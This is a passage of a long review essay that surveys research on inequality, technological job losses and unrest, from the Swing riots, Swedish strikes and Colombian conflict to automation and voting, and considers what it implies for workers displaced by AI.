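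The Asia Foundation's *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (2020), a review of the whole literature, concluded with certainty only that economic and political inequality between a country's ethnic groups makes civil war more likely. It found the evidence on other kinds of groups and conflict much less secure.

### Rebellions of the poor

Research on ethnic groups leaves open whether income gaps between individuals matter in wars that are not about ethnicity. Lists of civil wars include conflicts that income inequality is unlikely to predict, such as army factions fighting over the presidency or warlords fighting over diamonds. In *The inequality–conflict nexus re-examined* (2014), Henrikas Bartusevičius therefore looked only at popular rebellions, in which large numbers of ordinary people take part. He found that these were more likely in countries with more unequal incomes and schooling.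 Earlier studies may have found no link between inequality and civil war partly because they combined different kinds of war.

Evidence from within Nepal supports this. Maoist rebels there began fighting the government in 1996 in the name of the poor. *More Inequality, More Killings* counted the people they had killed by 2003 in each of 3,857 villages and found more killings where inequality was greater. This held whether inequality was measured by the Gini coefficient or by gaps between groups. The study compared villages within the same district, so differences between districts, such as how mountainous they were, could not explain the result. It also used instrumental variables, because rebels can change a village's inequality by killing or driving out landowners.

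The Nepalese study explains where killings happened once the war was under way, but the war might have started even without inequality. The study is still a useful counterexample to the idea that only ethnic inequality matters. The Maoists had an armed organisation and an ideology that gave poor villagers someone to blame. Office workers displaced by AI currently have neither, and would need something similar before Nepal became a close comparison.

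### Budget cuts, graduates and youth uprisings

Protests and riots are closer than civil war to most of what people fear from AI, but the findings on their link to income inequality are no more consistent. Justino (2022), in *Revisiting the links between economic inequality and political violence*, cites studies finding that inequality increases collective action, reduces it or has no effect. Researchers have had more success linking unrest to particular economic disappointments.

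One such disappointment is losing public services or benefits. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth's *Austerity and Anarchy* compares government budgets with unrest in European countries from 1919 to 2008. Their index of unrest adds up riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions. The index rose when governments cut spending, and recessions, which often cause cuts, did not explain the pattern. Tax increases had little effect. Unrest after cuts was less likely where courts and legislatures placed firmer limits on the government.

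AI could cause unrest by leading governments to cut spending, even if nobody is angry about AI. Many governments raise much of their money from taxes on pay. If income shifts from wages to profits, and companies can move profits abroad, tax revenue may fall just as more people need help. If a government responded by cutting pensions or unemployment benefits, any protesters would probably gather outside parliament rather than a data centre. Cuts like these preceded unrest in Ponticelli and Voth's data, but their index combines peaceful demonstrations with killings, so a rise in it does not necessarily mean more violence.

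Filipe Campante and Davin Chor studied people who earn less than their schooling would predict, a disappointment similar to what AI may be causing among young graduates. Using the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, they estimated each person's expected earnings from their schooling and other characteristics. People who earned less than expected were more likely to join demonstrations, strikes and other protests. Part of their explanation is that education makes people better at political organising, and those who can't find well-paid work for their skills give up less by using them in politics. Comparing countries, they also found that governments were more likely to lose power where schooling had risen but the economy was weak, as in several Arab countries before the uprisings of 2011.

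Campante and Chor's work is probably the best cross-country evidence for expecting unrest from the loss of entry-level professional jobs. It supports a milder version of Turchin's argument about surplus graduates, because the activity they measured was mostly peaceful. The Arab uprisings also began largely as peaceful protests, and in Syria and Libya they became civil wars after governments fired on the protesters. The number of disappointed graduates may therefore be a better predictor of whether protests start than of whether they turn violent.

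Young people have led several uprisings since 2024. In Kenya, crowds broke into parliament in June 2024 over a bill to raise taxes, which the president then abandoned. In Bangladesh, students protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Security forces killed hundreds of people, and the prime minister fled in August 2024. In Nepal, protesters had been sharing pictures of the luxuries enjoyed by politicians' children. They burned the parliament building in September 2025 after the government blocked social media and police shot demonstrators. Weeks later in Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts ended with the army taking over.

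Good jobs for young people were scarce in all four countries, but they are also scarce in many countries that had no uprising, so a list of uprisings isn't enough to establish what caused them. To test whether poor job prospects matter, researchers would have to include countries without uprisings and check whether prospects had been worse, or had worsened faster, in the countries that had them. The four uprisings also depended heavily on events that no economic indicator would have predicted, such as a tax bill, a court ruling that restored a job quota, or a ban on social media. In each country, the protesters' main target was the government. If AI worsens young people's prospects elsewhere, politicians may be at greater risk than AI companies.

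### Occupation, age, place and ownership

Whether people gain or lose from AI depends mainly on their occupation, age, location and assets. Ethnicity usually matters less, so the best-supported finding in this research doesn't apply directly.

An ethnic group is easier to organise for conflict than a group of translators, who can retrain and leave the occupation if they lose work. Members of an ethnic group are born into it, often live near one another and already share leaders, media and places of worship. Østby (2008), in *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict*, argues that inequality along ethnic lines can strengthen both a group's grievances and its cohesion. Cohesion helps the group overcome the free-rider problem, because neighbours who fight will criticise those who stay at home.

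Justino's account of protest can also be applied to groups that are not ethnic. She argues that protest turns violent when relations between two groups are hostile and each group is well organised internally. In her view, common interests restrain violence even between unequal groups. She cites Indian towns where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims helped keep the peace. Employers and workers have had a similar tie, since each needs the other. AI could weaken it, because an owner who needs few workers has less reason to keep them content. Pension funds that hold shares in AI companies may preserve some common interest, but only for people with pensions.

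Of the divisions AI could create, those between regions are the most like ethnic divisions. Regions have their own politicians and newspapers, and wealth gaps predicted wars over territory in Cederman and colleagues' data. They mention Aceh in Indonesia and the Ijaw people of the Niger Delta, where outsiders took the wealth under a group's homeland. A region that mines metals for AI chips and gets little in return could develop the same complaint. The finding about rich groups suggests that a region with a successful AI industry might also come to resent sharing its income with the rest of the country, a possibility that warnings about AI rarely mention. American counties that host data centres fit neither case well, because their residents vote, sit in legislatures and can refuse permission to build.

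Age is a less stable division, because young people grow older and parents who support an unemployed graduate share the problem. But people who finish university in the same bad year have a common experience and are easy to reach online, and the recent uprisings suggest that this can be enough to organise large protests quickly. A government's own rules can also sharpen a division. In Bangladesh, good jobs were already scarce, and the quota made clear to students exactly who would get the ones they wanted. If AI made junior jobs scarce, an employer or government that reserved the remaining ones for a favoured group could have a similar effect.

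Evidence on class is the relevant evidence for gaps in occupation and ownership. Bartusevičius's results and the Nepalese killings suggest that the poor sometimes rebel as a class, mostly in countries much poorer than those that lead in AI. In rich countries, such a movement would need a union, party or other organisation that could unite people whom AI affects in very different ways, a difficulty Balcazar pointed out. Such organisations can also use their strength peacefully.

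These divisions become more dangerous where they coincide with ethnic ones. Suppose one ethnic group holds most of a country's call-centre and clerical jobs but has no share in government, while another owns most of the businesses. AI would then widen the income gap between the ethnic groups as well as the one between workers and owners, and the research on civil war would apply directly. The countries to worry about most are therefore poor, ethnically divided ones that depend on office work AI can do, whether or not they have AI companies.

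## Natural experiments: what new machines and sudden job losses did

People fear a sudden change from AI, so natural experiments test that fear better than comparisons of countries do. In a natural experiment, something outside people's control, such as the soil or a world price, exposes some places to a shock and spares similar ones, and researchers compare what happens next. Studies of new machines, falling prices and foreign competition have found people rioting, striking, joining armed groups or changing their vote.

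### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husks. English farm workers used to thresh by hand through the winter, and the work provided up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Each worker could thresh about five times as much with a horse-powered machine as by hand, and about ten times as much with a water-powered one. Early machines were expensive and unreliable, but they spread faster after 1810 as prices fell.

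Riots broke out in Kent in August 1830. By 1832, people in 45 counties had taken part in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Some sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". The army eventually restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Historians have blamed these riots on bad weather, a poor harvest, strained poor relief, Irish immigration and news of revolutions in France and Belgium, as well as on the machines. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to measure how much the machines contributed to the riots across 9,674 parishes of England and Wales. A historical society had already compiled a list of the riots from court records and newspapers, but there was no count of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers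 for the phrase "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, which either offered farms with a thresher for sale or rent or listed a manufacturer's customers. They added the machines mentioned in the Board of Agriculture's surveys.

People rioted in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine and in 13.6% of those without one. But only about one parish in nineteen had a recorded machine, so roughly nine in ten parishes with riots had none on record.

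Caprettini and Voth also report that winter unemployment was 7.6% where threshers had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, with no such difference in summer. That is what one would expect if the machines took away winter work. But both figures are well below the average winter unemployment of 12.8% given in the paper's summary of the data. They may instead measure the gap between winter and summer unemployment, which averaged 5.5 percentage points. Either way, winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher where threshers had spread, which seems a small difference for the largest wave of unrest in English history. Threshers may also have cut the pay and hours of people who still had work. The unemployment data date from 1834 and cover only about 600 parishes.

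### How many riots per machine

Parishes with threshers differed from the rest in other ways, which could make a simple comparison misleading. Caprettini and Voth therefore adjusted for population density, the share of farm workers, the balance of men and women, the region, and the distance to the nearest town with a newspaper and to Elham, the village where the riots began. After these adjustments, each recorded thresher was associated with 0.353 more riots, which is more than the average parish's total of 0.308.

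That estimate could be too low if farmers avoided buying threshers where they expected trouble, or too high if something else led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrumental variable. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit. Heavy clay soils in Britain were hard to work, so farmers on them grew less wheat and had less use for a thresher. Farmers had no control over where the clay was, and modern geological maps still show it. In this analysis, they also adjusted for how well the local climate suited cereals.

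The estimate that uses the soil is one effect divided by another:

extra riots per thresher = (effect of heavy soil on riots) / (effect of heavy soil on threshers) = −0.214 / −0.033 ≈ 6.5

A parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.214 fewer riots and 0.033 fewer recorded threshers than a similar parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through threshers, the difference in threshers must explain the whole difference in riots. Dividing the unrounded difference in riots by the unrounded difference in threshers gives 6.557 riots per thresher, almost nineteen times the ordinary estimate.

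Poor records explain much of the gap between the two estimates. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a thresher in only 36 of them, so there may have been about nine real machines for each recorded one. Caprettini and Voth point out that errors in the count make the ordinary estimate too small. The undercount also makes the instrumented estimate too large, because that estimate divides soil's effect on riots by its effect on recorded threshers, which is much smaller than its effect on real ones. If the effect on real threshers is nine times as large, each one caused about 0.7 riots, about twice the ordinary estimate. This correction is rough, since parishes where rioters broke machines may not be typical.

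Dividing by such a small number also magnifies any flaw in the instrument. If wheat-growing parishes had 0.05 more riots each for some other reason, such as larger farms with more hired workers, that alone would add 1.5 riots to the estimated effect of each thresher. Caprettini and Voth checked for such differences and found that heavy soil was unrelated to spending on poor relief, people's occupations or riots before 1830. But their newspaper search found fewer than 700 incidents in the seven decades before 1830, too few for the check on earlier riots to reveal a modest difference.

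The estimate of 6.557 riots per thresher seems too high, because the parishes' roughly 600 recorded threshers would then have caused about 3,900 riots, when only about 3,000 took place. At the low end of the margin of error, about 3.1 riots per thresher, the recorded machines would account for about 60% of the riots. Under the ordinary estimate, they would account for only 7%, though unrecorded machines must have added to that. Threshers very probably caused some of the unrest, but their share could be anywhere from a small part to most of it.

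Some of the link may also arise because rioters could only smash threshers in parishes that had them. Rioters attacked 514 threshers in the second half of 1830, about one for every six incidents in the whole wave.

### Lost commons and nearby factories

In *Kill the machines* (American Economic Association, 2020), Hans-Joachim Voth compares the riots to a wildfire. He says someone will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry.

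One reason was enclosure, in which landowners took over common land where labourers had kept cows or sheep. Families who lost this land depended almost entirely on wages. Threshing machines were strongly associated with riots where enclosure had gone furthest, and much more weakly elsewhere.

Threshing machines were less strongly associated with riots where labourers had other work nearby. Caprettini and Voth measured each parish's distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. The association was only a third as strong in the nearer half of parishes as in the farther half. They explain this with Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice", arguing that a labourer who could move to a factory town had less reason to stay and fight.

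Both results come from ordinary comparisons, because the soil instrument became too weak once the sample was split, and Caprettini and Voth call them only suggestive. Parishes also counted as "near" a manufacturing centre if they were within about 74 kilometres of one. Still, the results are what one would expect if people riot partly because they have nowhere else to go.

How many people lose work at once matters too. Voth notes that most technological job losses have affected only a few percent of the workforce, as when self-dial phones replaced telephone operators. But threshing had kept a large part of the rural workforce busy for months, and the machines created no skilled jobs. Horses, women and boys took over from the men. A translator who loses work to AI today might retrain as a bookkeeper or a programmer, but AI can do much of that work too. If AI reduced hiring in many office occupations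 at once, people who lost work in one would have fewer jobs to move to in the others.

The riots don't show whether people were angry about their own losses or about the farmers' gains, because the machines raised landowners' profits and reduced labourers' share of income at the same time.

### Electricity and strikes in Sweden

In Sweden almost a century later, electric motors also replaced people who threshed by hand. Workers there responded to electricity mainly by asking for higher pay.

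Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo studied 2,470 Swedish parishes during the building of the country's electricity grid in *More Power to the People* (2021). Fewer than 5% of parishes had a connection in 1906, and more than 40% did by 1916. The state planned a line between two large hydroelectric plants, Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, and 192 parishes got electricity because they lay along the route. In 1900, these parishes had similar workforces and numbers of strikes to parishes elsewhere. Molinder and colleagues compared the change in strikes in these parishes with the change in the rest of the country.

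Electricity increased strikes by about 11% and the number of strikers by about 42%. Strikes for higher wages increased by almost 10% and made up most of the extra strikes, while strikes against layoffs or wage cuts increased by about 3%. Strikes were most common in industries that were hiring. Parishes along the power line had no unusual increase in strikes before the electricity arrived.

These percentages understate the proportional rise in strikes, because Molinder and colleagues measured the logarithm of one plus their number. The average parish had only about 0.3 strikes in a period of several years, so an 11% rise on this scale means roughly 0.14 extra strikes, an increase of nearly half. The 3% rise in strikes against layoffs and wage cuts could also be a large proportional increase, because those strikes were much rarer to begin with. Electricity may therefore have made some Swedish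 workers fear for their jobs after all, even though more saw a chance to bargain.

Electricity gave workers bargaining power because employers needed more of them, and because firms that had invested in electric machinery lost more during strikes. Swedish workers were also much better organised than English labourers had been. About half of the metalworkers belonged to a union by 1900, and organised strikes had been replacing riots in Sweden for decades. Farm labourers, who were most likely to lose work to electric motors, had no lasting national union until 1918. If organisation keeps people from rioting, farm labourers were the most likely to riot, but Molinder and colleagues counted only strikes, so we can't tell from their study whether any did.

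A strike works only if the employer still needs the strikers. The electricians who build data centres could probably win a share of the AI gains by striking, but translators whose clients have switched to software and graduates whom nobody has hired could not.

### Falling wages where armed groups are recruiting

Guerrillas and paramilitaries were already fighting a civil war in Colombia when shifts in world prices changed the value of local crops and minerals. Dube and Vargas (2013) used these shifts to test whether low wages drive people into armed groups, comparing more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. World prices suit this test because they depend largely on events in other countries.

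The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. This led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more deaths in municipalities that grew coffee than in those that didn't. Wages and working hours also fell in the coffee-growing municipalities, so people gave up less by joining an armed group. Dube and Vargas used satellite images to check whether coffee farmers had switched to coca, the plant used to make cocaine, and found no sign that this explained the violence. The size of the effect is uncertain, since their earlier draft, *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2009), estimated the increase in guerrilla attacks at only 4%.

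Oil had the opposite pattern. Its price rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality rose by an additional 14%. Royalties gave local governments more money that armed groups could steal or extort, and kidnappings of politicians increased. Coal and gold followed the pattern of oil, while sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed that of coffee.

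Neither result depends on anyone resenting another person's success. Violence increased when coffee growers and their workers became poorer together, and it also increased when the oil boom made money available to steal, even though the boom itself had made nobody poorer.

Colombia also had armed groups that poor people could join to support themselves. Paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the official minimum wage, and the largest guerrilla group provided food and clothing.

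Higher unemployment can coincide with less violence, even where armed groups are recruiting. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) compared local unemployment with insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines. Within the same areas over time, higher unemployment went with fewer attacks on government and allied forces in all three countries, but had no significant link with attacks that killed civilians. The paper also cites research by Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, who found fewer Palestinian suicide attacks where unemployment was higher.

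Unemployment itself may not have reduced violence in these places. Checkpoints and blast walls can stop both insurgents and trade, which would reduce attacks and jobs together. Alternatively, poorer residents may accept less money to inform on insurgents. Berman and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and nothing like a world price shifted unemployment independently of the fighting. Dube and Vargas therefore have better evidence about what causes violence, but Berman and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt that creating jobs will always reduce it. An insurgency may lack information or safe places to hide rather than recruits, and its members may also have ordinary jobs.

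### Unemployment and far-right crime in Germany

Rich countries have seldom had armed groups that recruit on this scale, so crime by political extremists is a closer comparison for them. In *Unemployment and Right-wing Extremist Crime* (2011), Armin Falk, Andreas Kuhn and Josef Zweimüller studied monthly German police records of far-right offences in each state. Higher unemployment was associated with more of these offences. Differences in unemployment also accounted for most of the gap in offences between eastern and western states, which others had attributed to the east's communist past.

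The link with unemployment was much stronger for non-violent offences, such as displaying banned symbols, than for violent ones. Total unemployment also predicted the offences better than youth unemployment did, although many offenders were young. Some of them may have been reacting to unemployment in their families. Siedler (2007), in *Does Parental Unemployment Cause Right-Wing Extremism?*, found in three German data sets that young people who had grown up with unemployed parents were more likely to hold far-right views, particularly hostility to foreigners.

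State-by-state records can't show who committed the crimes or why, and unemployment did not rise at random across states. The study is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than the studies that used soil or coffee prices. It still suggests that violence connected with job losses can harm people who played no part in those losses. Far-right offenders typically target immigrants and minorities rather than employers or machines.

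### Robots, imports and votes

Industrial robots replaced many factory workers in Europe without provoking anything like the Swing riots, but they did affect elections. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

A welder who loses her job to a robot may be driving a van by the next election, so her current job would make her look unaffected. Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated which occupations each person would probably have had in the local labour market before automation. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots. People more exposed to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers adjusted for views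 on immigration, cultural traditionalism and other known influences.

An earlier paper, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), used robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, in case local politics had affected how many robots firms bought. People more exposed to robot adoption felt worse off, were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and were less confident that they could influence politics.

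Competition from Chinese imports had similar effects in the United States. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi compared areas by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. Areas with more competition shifted towards the Republicans in presidential elections between 2000 and 2016. Of these areas, those with white majorities became more likely to elect conservative Republicans to Congress, while those where minorities formed the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderates became less likely to win in both. People who suffered the same economic shock therefore moved in opposite political directions, which supports Balcazar's doubt that workers harmed by AI would form a united front.

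Colantone told Bocconi University that import competition caused whole industrial districts to decline, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and could, in principle, pay for redistribution. AI resembles robots in this respect when the firms that profit from it are in the same country as the workers they displace. A country whose call centres lose their foreign clients to AI is closer to an American furniture town that lost its customers to China.

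None of these election studies tested for violence, so they do not prove that voting replaced it. An increase from two violent incidents a year to four would not have appeared in their data. But unrest on the scale of the Swing riots would have been hard to miss, and Caprettini and Voth describe unrest caused by technological unemployment as rare so far.

### Riot, strike or vote

Workers in these cases differed in whether they could find other work, whether they had an organisation and whether they could vote.

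| Shock | Other work | Organisation | Right to vote | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines, England and Wales, 1830–32 | Scarce in winter, better near factory towns | Few unions in the countryside | Almost no labourers | More riots |
| Electricity, Sweden, 1907–20 | Growing outside farming | Strong unions in industry, weak ones on farms | Most men from 1909 | More strikes, mostly for higher pay |
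| Coffee prices, Colombia, 1997–2003 | Lower wages and fewer hours | Armed groups that were recruiting | Yes | More attacks and deaths |
| Robots, western Europe, 1999–2015 | Varied by region | Unions in decline | Yes | More support for the radical right |
| Chinese imports, United States, 2000–16 | Scarce in many factory towns | Few private-sector unions | Yes | Shifts to the right and away from moderates |

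The best evidence is for the effect of having other jobs available, because Caprettini and Voth could compare parishes within one country, under the same laws and in the same years. Even this evidence is only suggestive. The evidence on organisation and voting comes mainly from comparing countries and periods that differed in many other ways. In Sweden, for example, electricity created jobs, which might have been enough to prevent riots even if nobody had belonged to a union.

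Organisation seems to affect how people fight more than whether they do. Swedish unions could call a strike, negotiate, and then end the strike. English farm labourers had little chance to build anything similar. In 1834, a court sentenced six of them, from Tolpuddle in Dorset, to transportation to Australia for swearing a secret oath when they formed a union. In Colombia, armies were the organisations ready to recruit poor coffee workers. Unions may also influence how people vote. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig says he suspects that the decline of unions helps explain why distress over automation benefited the right. He was still collecting data to test this.

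The right to vote gives people an easier and safer way to punish a government than rioting. English labourers couldn't vote in 1830, and most of the men among them couldn't until 1884. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck argue that the Swing riots helped to bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. This partly fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, although most of the new voters were not the people who had rioted. But voting doesn't prevent all violence. Colombians could vote, and so could Germans when far-right crime in their country rose with unemployment. The right to vote may do more to prevent riots than attacks by a few people.

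Most people whom AI might displace in rich countries can vote, few belong to strong unions, and nobody knows how much other work they will find. On this evidence, they are most likely to respond by changing how they vote. That depends on whether they believe votes still matter, and Jacobs found signs of doubt in the four-country survey of attitudes to work and AI. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to call the political system "rigged". The difference was largest among those who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status. People who worked mainly for the money were the most eager to dismantle existing political institutions, whether or not they expected AI to harm their industry. Jacobs measured opinions only once, so people who already distrusted politics may have expected worse from AI.

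## Surveys and experiments: who feels deprived and who supports violence

Records of riots, strikes and elections show what people did, but seldom what they thought. Researchers can use surveys to ask people whether they feel cheated and whether they would accept violence. But hardly anyone who answers a survey will ever commit violence, so this research reveals much more about opinions than about actions.

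### Approving of violence and committing it

Radicalisation of opinion means coming to approve of violence for a cause, and radicalisation of action means coming to commit it. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) estimates that less than 1% of people with radical opinions ever act on them. Most people who commit political violence probably approve of it first, but what changes people's opinions may not be what leads a few of them to act.

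In *Inequality and Radicalisation*, Franc and Pavlović (2023) screened more than 5,000 items for evidence on both subjects and kept 141 publications. They found that socio-political inequality, such as discrimination or a lack of rights, was more consistently linked to radical opinions and terrorism than economic inequality was. Economic inequality mattered more for radical actions.

Franc, Poli and Pavlović explain in *What Is the Connection between Inequalities and Radicalisation?* that findings on how economic conditions relate to support for violence are especially inconsistent. In Muslim-majority countries, some studies found more support for acts such as suicide bombing among less educated people, and others found more among the educated. Feeling poor was mostly unrelated to support. In one experiment in Pakistan, people who felt poor were less favourable to militants, especially if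 they also thought the country was very violent. Poor people may suffer most from militants' attacks, which would give them a reason to oppose the militants.

Perceived injustice predicted radical views better. People who thought they or their group were treated unfairly were more likely to express such views, both in Muslim-majority countries and in Europe, and the few studies of the far right found the same pattern. Some of this consistency may come from better methods, since researchers usually measured injustice with several questions and used more advanced statistics.

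There is less evidence on actions, with only 15 publications about the lives of known militants. Members of Islamist terrorist groups in Muslim-majority countries tended to be better educated than other people, while Islamist militants in western Europe tended to be less educated and poorer. The review covered only research on Islamist and far-right radicalisation published from 2001 to 2017, so its results may not apply to people who attack AI companies.

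If perceived injustice matters more than income, how AI treats people could matter more than how much money it makes for its owners. The accountability gap that Veilleux-Lepage describes would then be especially dangerous.

Wolfowicz and colleagues combined 127 studies from 20 mostly rich democracies and measured how strongly about a hundred factors were associated with radical opinions, intentions or actions. Social background, including income and education, generally had the weakest associations. Experiences and attitudes had somewhat stronger ones, and the strongest were for psychological traits and factors that also predict ordinary crime, such as low self-control and having friends who break the law.

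Even so, most of the links were weak. Researchers express them as correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose they split people into upper and lower halves by a risk factor, and again by support for violence. If the two were unrelated, 50% of the people in the upper half for the factor would also be in the upper half for support. That share would be about 53% with a correlation of 0.1, 60% with 0.3 and 67% with 0.5, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. Wolfowicz and colleagues treat 0.3 as the threshold for a moderate link, and only a small number of factors reached it.

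Unemployment was more strongly linked to radical actions in Europe than elsewhere, which is consistent with the German records of far-right crime. But most of the studies questioned people only once, so they can't show whether the risk factor or the radicalisation came first.

### Personal and group grievances

Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues' review of relative deprivation, which covered about 186,000 people, suggests one reason why results in the field are so often weak. Many researchers asked whether people had less than others without asking whether they were angry about it. Deprivation was more strongly linked to behaviour when the questions covered anger at unfairness, and when the kind of deprivation matched the kind of behaviour. Feeling worse off than one's colleagues better predicts what a person does alone, while feeling that one's group is worse off better predicts collective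 action.

Jonas Kunst and Milan Obaidi argued in a 2020 review that a sense of group deprivation explains violent extremism better than actual poverty does. Group deprivation, which Runciman called fraternal deprivation, gives people a shared complaint and a reason to believe they would be acting for others too. It can also motivate people who are doing well themselves but are angry about what happened to the rest of their group.

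Rottweiler and Gill (2022) surveyed 1,500 British adults in July 2020 for *Individual Differences in Personality Moderate the Effects of Perceived Group Deprivation*. Participants rated how unfairly Britain treated the group they identified with most, as well as statements such as "It's OK to support groups that use violence to fight injustices". Those who saw more injustice towards their group expressed more support for violence and more willingness to take part in it. Parts of this link were much stronger among people who craved status, wanted to be unique or felt entitled to special treatment, and weaker among forgiving people and those with good self-control.

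Rottweiler and Gill measured violent intentions partly with a statement about joining a protest against oppression "even if I thought the protest might turn violent", which a peaceful person could agree with. They also measured everything at the same time, so people who already approved of violence may have been quicker to see injustice. They do cite a meta-analysis in which group deprivation had a small to medium link with extremist attitudes and intentions, while income, education and unemployment had weak links or none.

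This research applies to people who lose work to AI only if they come to see themselves as a group, which is harder for translators than for members of an ethnic minority.

### Militants and their neighbours

In the best-known comparison of militants with the people around them, published in 2003, Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková examined 129 members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, who had died in the 1980s and early 1990s. About 28% came from poor families, compared with 33% of the Lebanese population, and 47% had at least some secondary education, compared with 38%. Krueger and Malečková also found, in opinion polls of Palestinians, that less educated people were no more likely than educated people to support attacks on Israelis.

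Claude Berrebi, whom Wolfowicz and colleagues cite, found that about 90% of the Palestinian terrorists he studied had full-time jobs, compared with 60% of the general population. These findings count against the idea that poverty itself makes people join terrorist groups. They are weaker evidence about who wants to join, because a group with many volunteers can select the most capable.

Comparing militants with the whole population also mixes up two steps, adopting radical views and acting on them. Comparing violent radicals with non-violent ones isolates the second step. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite one such study, by Gary LaFree and others, in which unemployment was more common among the violent radicals. Losing a job could therefore matter most for people who already hold extreme views, because it leaves them with more free time and less to lose.

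Extremism can also cause unemployment. Franc and colleagues describe former far-right activists in the Netherlands who had trouble at work after their activities became public, and they report similar findings from studies of British and American activists. If police discover that someone who attacked a data centre was unemployed, they would still need to find out when and why that person lost the job, since AI might have had nothing to do with it.

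### Inequality and support for revolution

In *Income Inequality and the Taste for Revolution* (2005), Robert MacCulloch tested whether inequality changes opinion. He used surveys that asked about a quarter of a million people to choose whether their society should be radically changed by revolutionary action, gradually improved by reforms, or defended as it was. After adjusting for personal characteristics and permanent differences between countries, he found that more people chose revolution when inequality in their country was high, and fewer did when incomes rose.

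This is some of the best evidence that wider income gaps make people want radical change, because it compares each country with itself at different times. Bandyopadhyay and Ijaz made the same kind of comparison but found at most a weak link between inequality and terrorism. Both results could be right if inequality changes many people's opinions but hardly any of them act. MacCulloch's question also didn't define "revolutionary", so some people who chose revolution may have been thinking of a general strike or a landslide election.

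His results on income suggest that if AI raised most people's incomes while making its owners far richer, the higher incomes would reduce support for revolution and the wider gap would increase it. If AI instead lowered most people's incomes while making its owners far richer, both changes would increase support.

### Telling people about automation

Surveys that measure fear of AI and political anger together can't show whether one causes the other. In Jacobs's survey, workers who thought AI was likely to take over their job would leave it for a smaller guaranteed income than other workers would. They may have given up on the job because of AI, or they may be pessimistic about both AI and their job. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who receives a piece of information.

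Baobao Zhang ran three such experiments with American workers for *No Rage Against the Machines*, a paper first released in 2019. Some workers received information about automation's past and possible future effects on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

Zhang's result suggests that warnings about AI alone will not radicalise people. But the experiments took place before ChatGPT, when the threat was more remote, and they measured views on policy rather than anger or support for violence. Reading about job losses is also very different from losing a job. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that people in western Europe who lived through automation did change how they voted.

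In another experiment from 2019, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found that people generally preferred to see other workers replaced by humans rather than robots, but preferred to be replaced by a robot when they imagined losing their own job. Being replaced by a robot threatened their self-worth less, although it made them more worried about their economic future. Relative deprivation depends on comparison, and few people compare themselves with software. A displaced worker's resentment may therefore depend on whether she thinks of the machine or of the people who profit from it.

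The University of Virginia's National Security Institute has collected more than 7,300 responses from American adults since June 2026 for its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). One experiment compared reactions to data centres, warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people judge the other three by their own advantages and drawbacks, but treat a proposed data centre as a question about the whole AI industry.

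If that is right, quieter cooling or lower power bills would not satisfy many opponents, because noise and bills are not their main objection. A data centre could also attract anger over jobs, wealth or human extinction that is unrelated to its local effects. However, the experiment measured opposition to a building, which is very different from wanting to damage it.

### Who expects to gain from AI

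Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Asked about the effect on themselves, 50% said good and 49% said bad. Strong views were mostly negative, with 15% calling AI extremely bad for them and 3% calling it extremely good.

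In the same poll, some 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 54% saw a high risk that it would increase economic inequality. This second figure was similar at every income level, but it was 66% among Democrats and 36% among Republicans. If personal hardship were the main reason for this worry, poorer people should have been more worried. People's views on AI and inequality seem to come partly from their politics, so they can expect more inequality without feeling deprived themselves.

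Young people are the most hostile to AI. In the ABC poll, 65% of those under 30 called it bad for society. Futurism's *Scared, Angry, Anxious* describes a Gallup survey in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year. According to Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believe that an employer replaced them or someone they know with AI.

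The 27% figure could result from a small number of job losses rather than mass displacement, because dozens of people can report the same layoff. If each person knows 50 others well enough to hear about a job loss, only about 0.6% of people would need to have lost a job this way. Some respondents may also be wrong about the cause.

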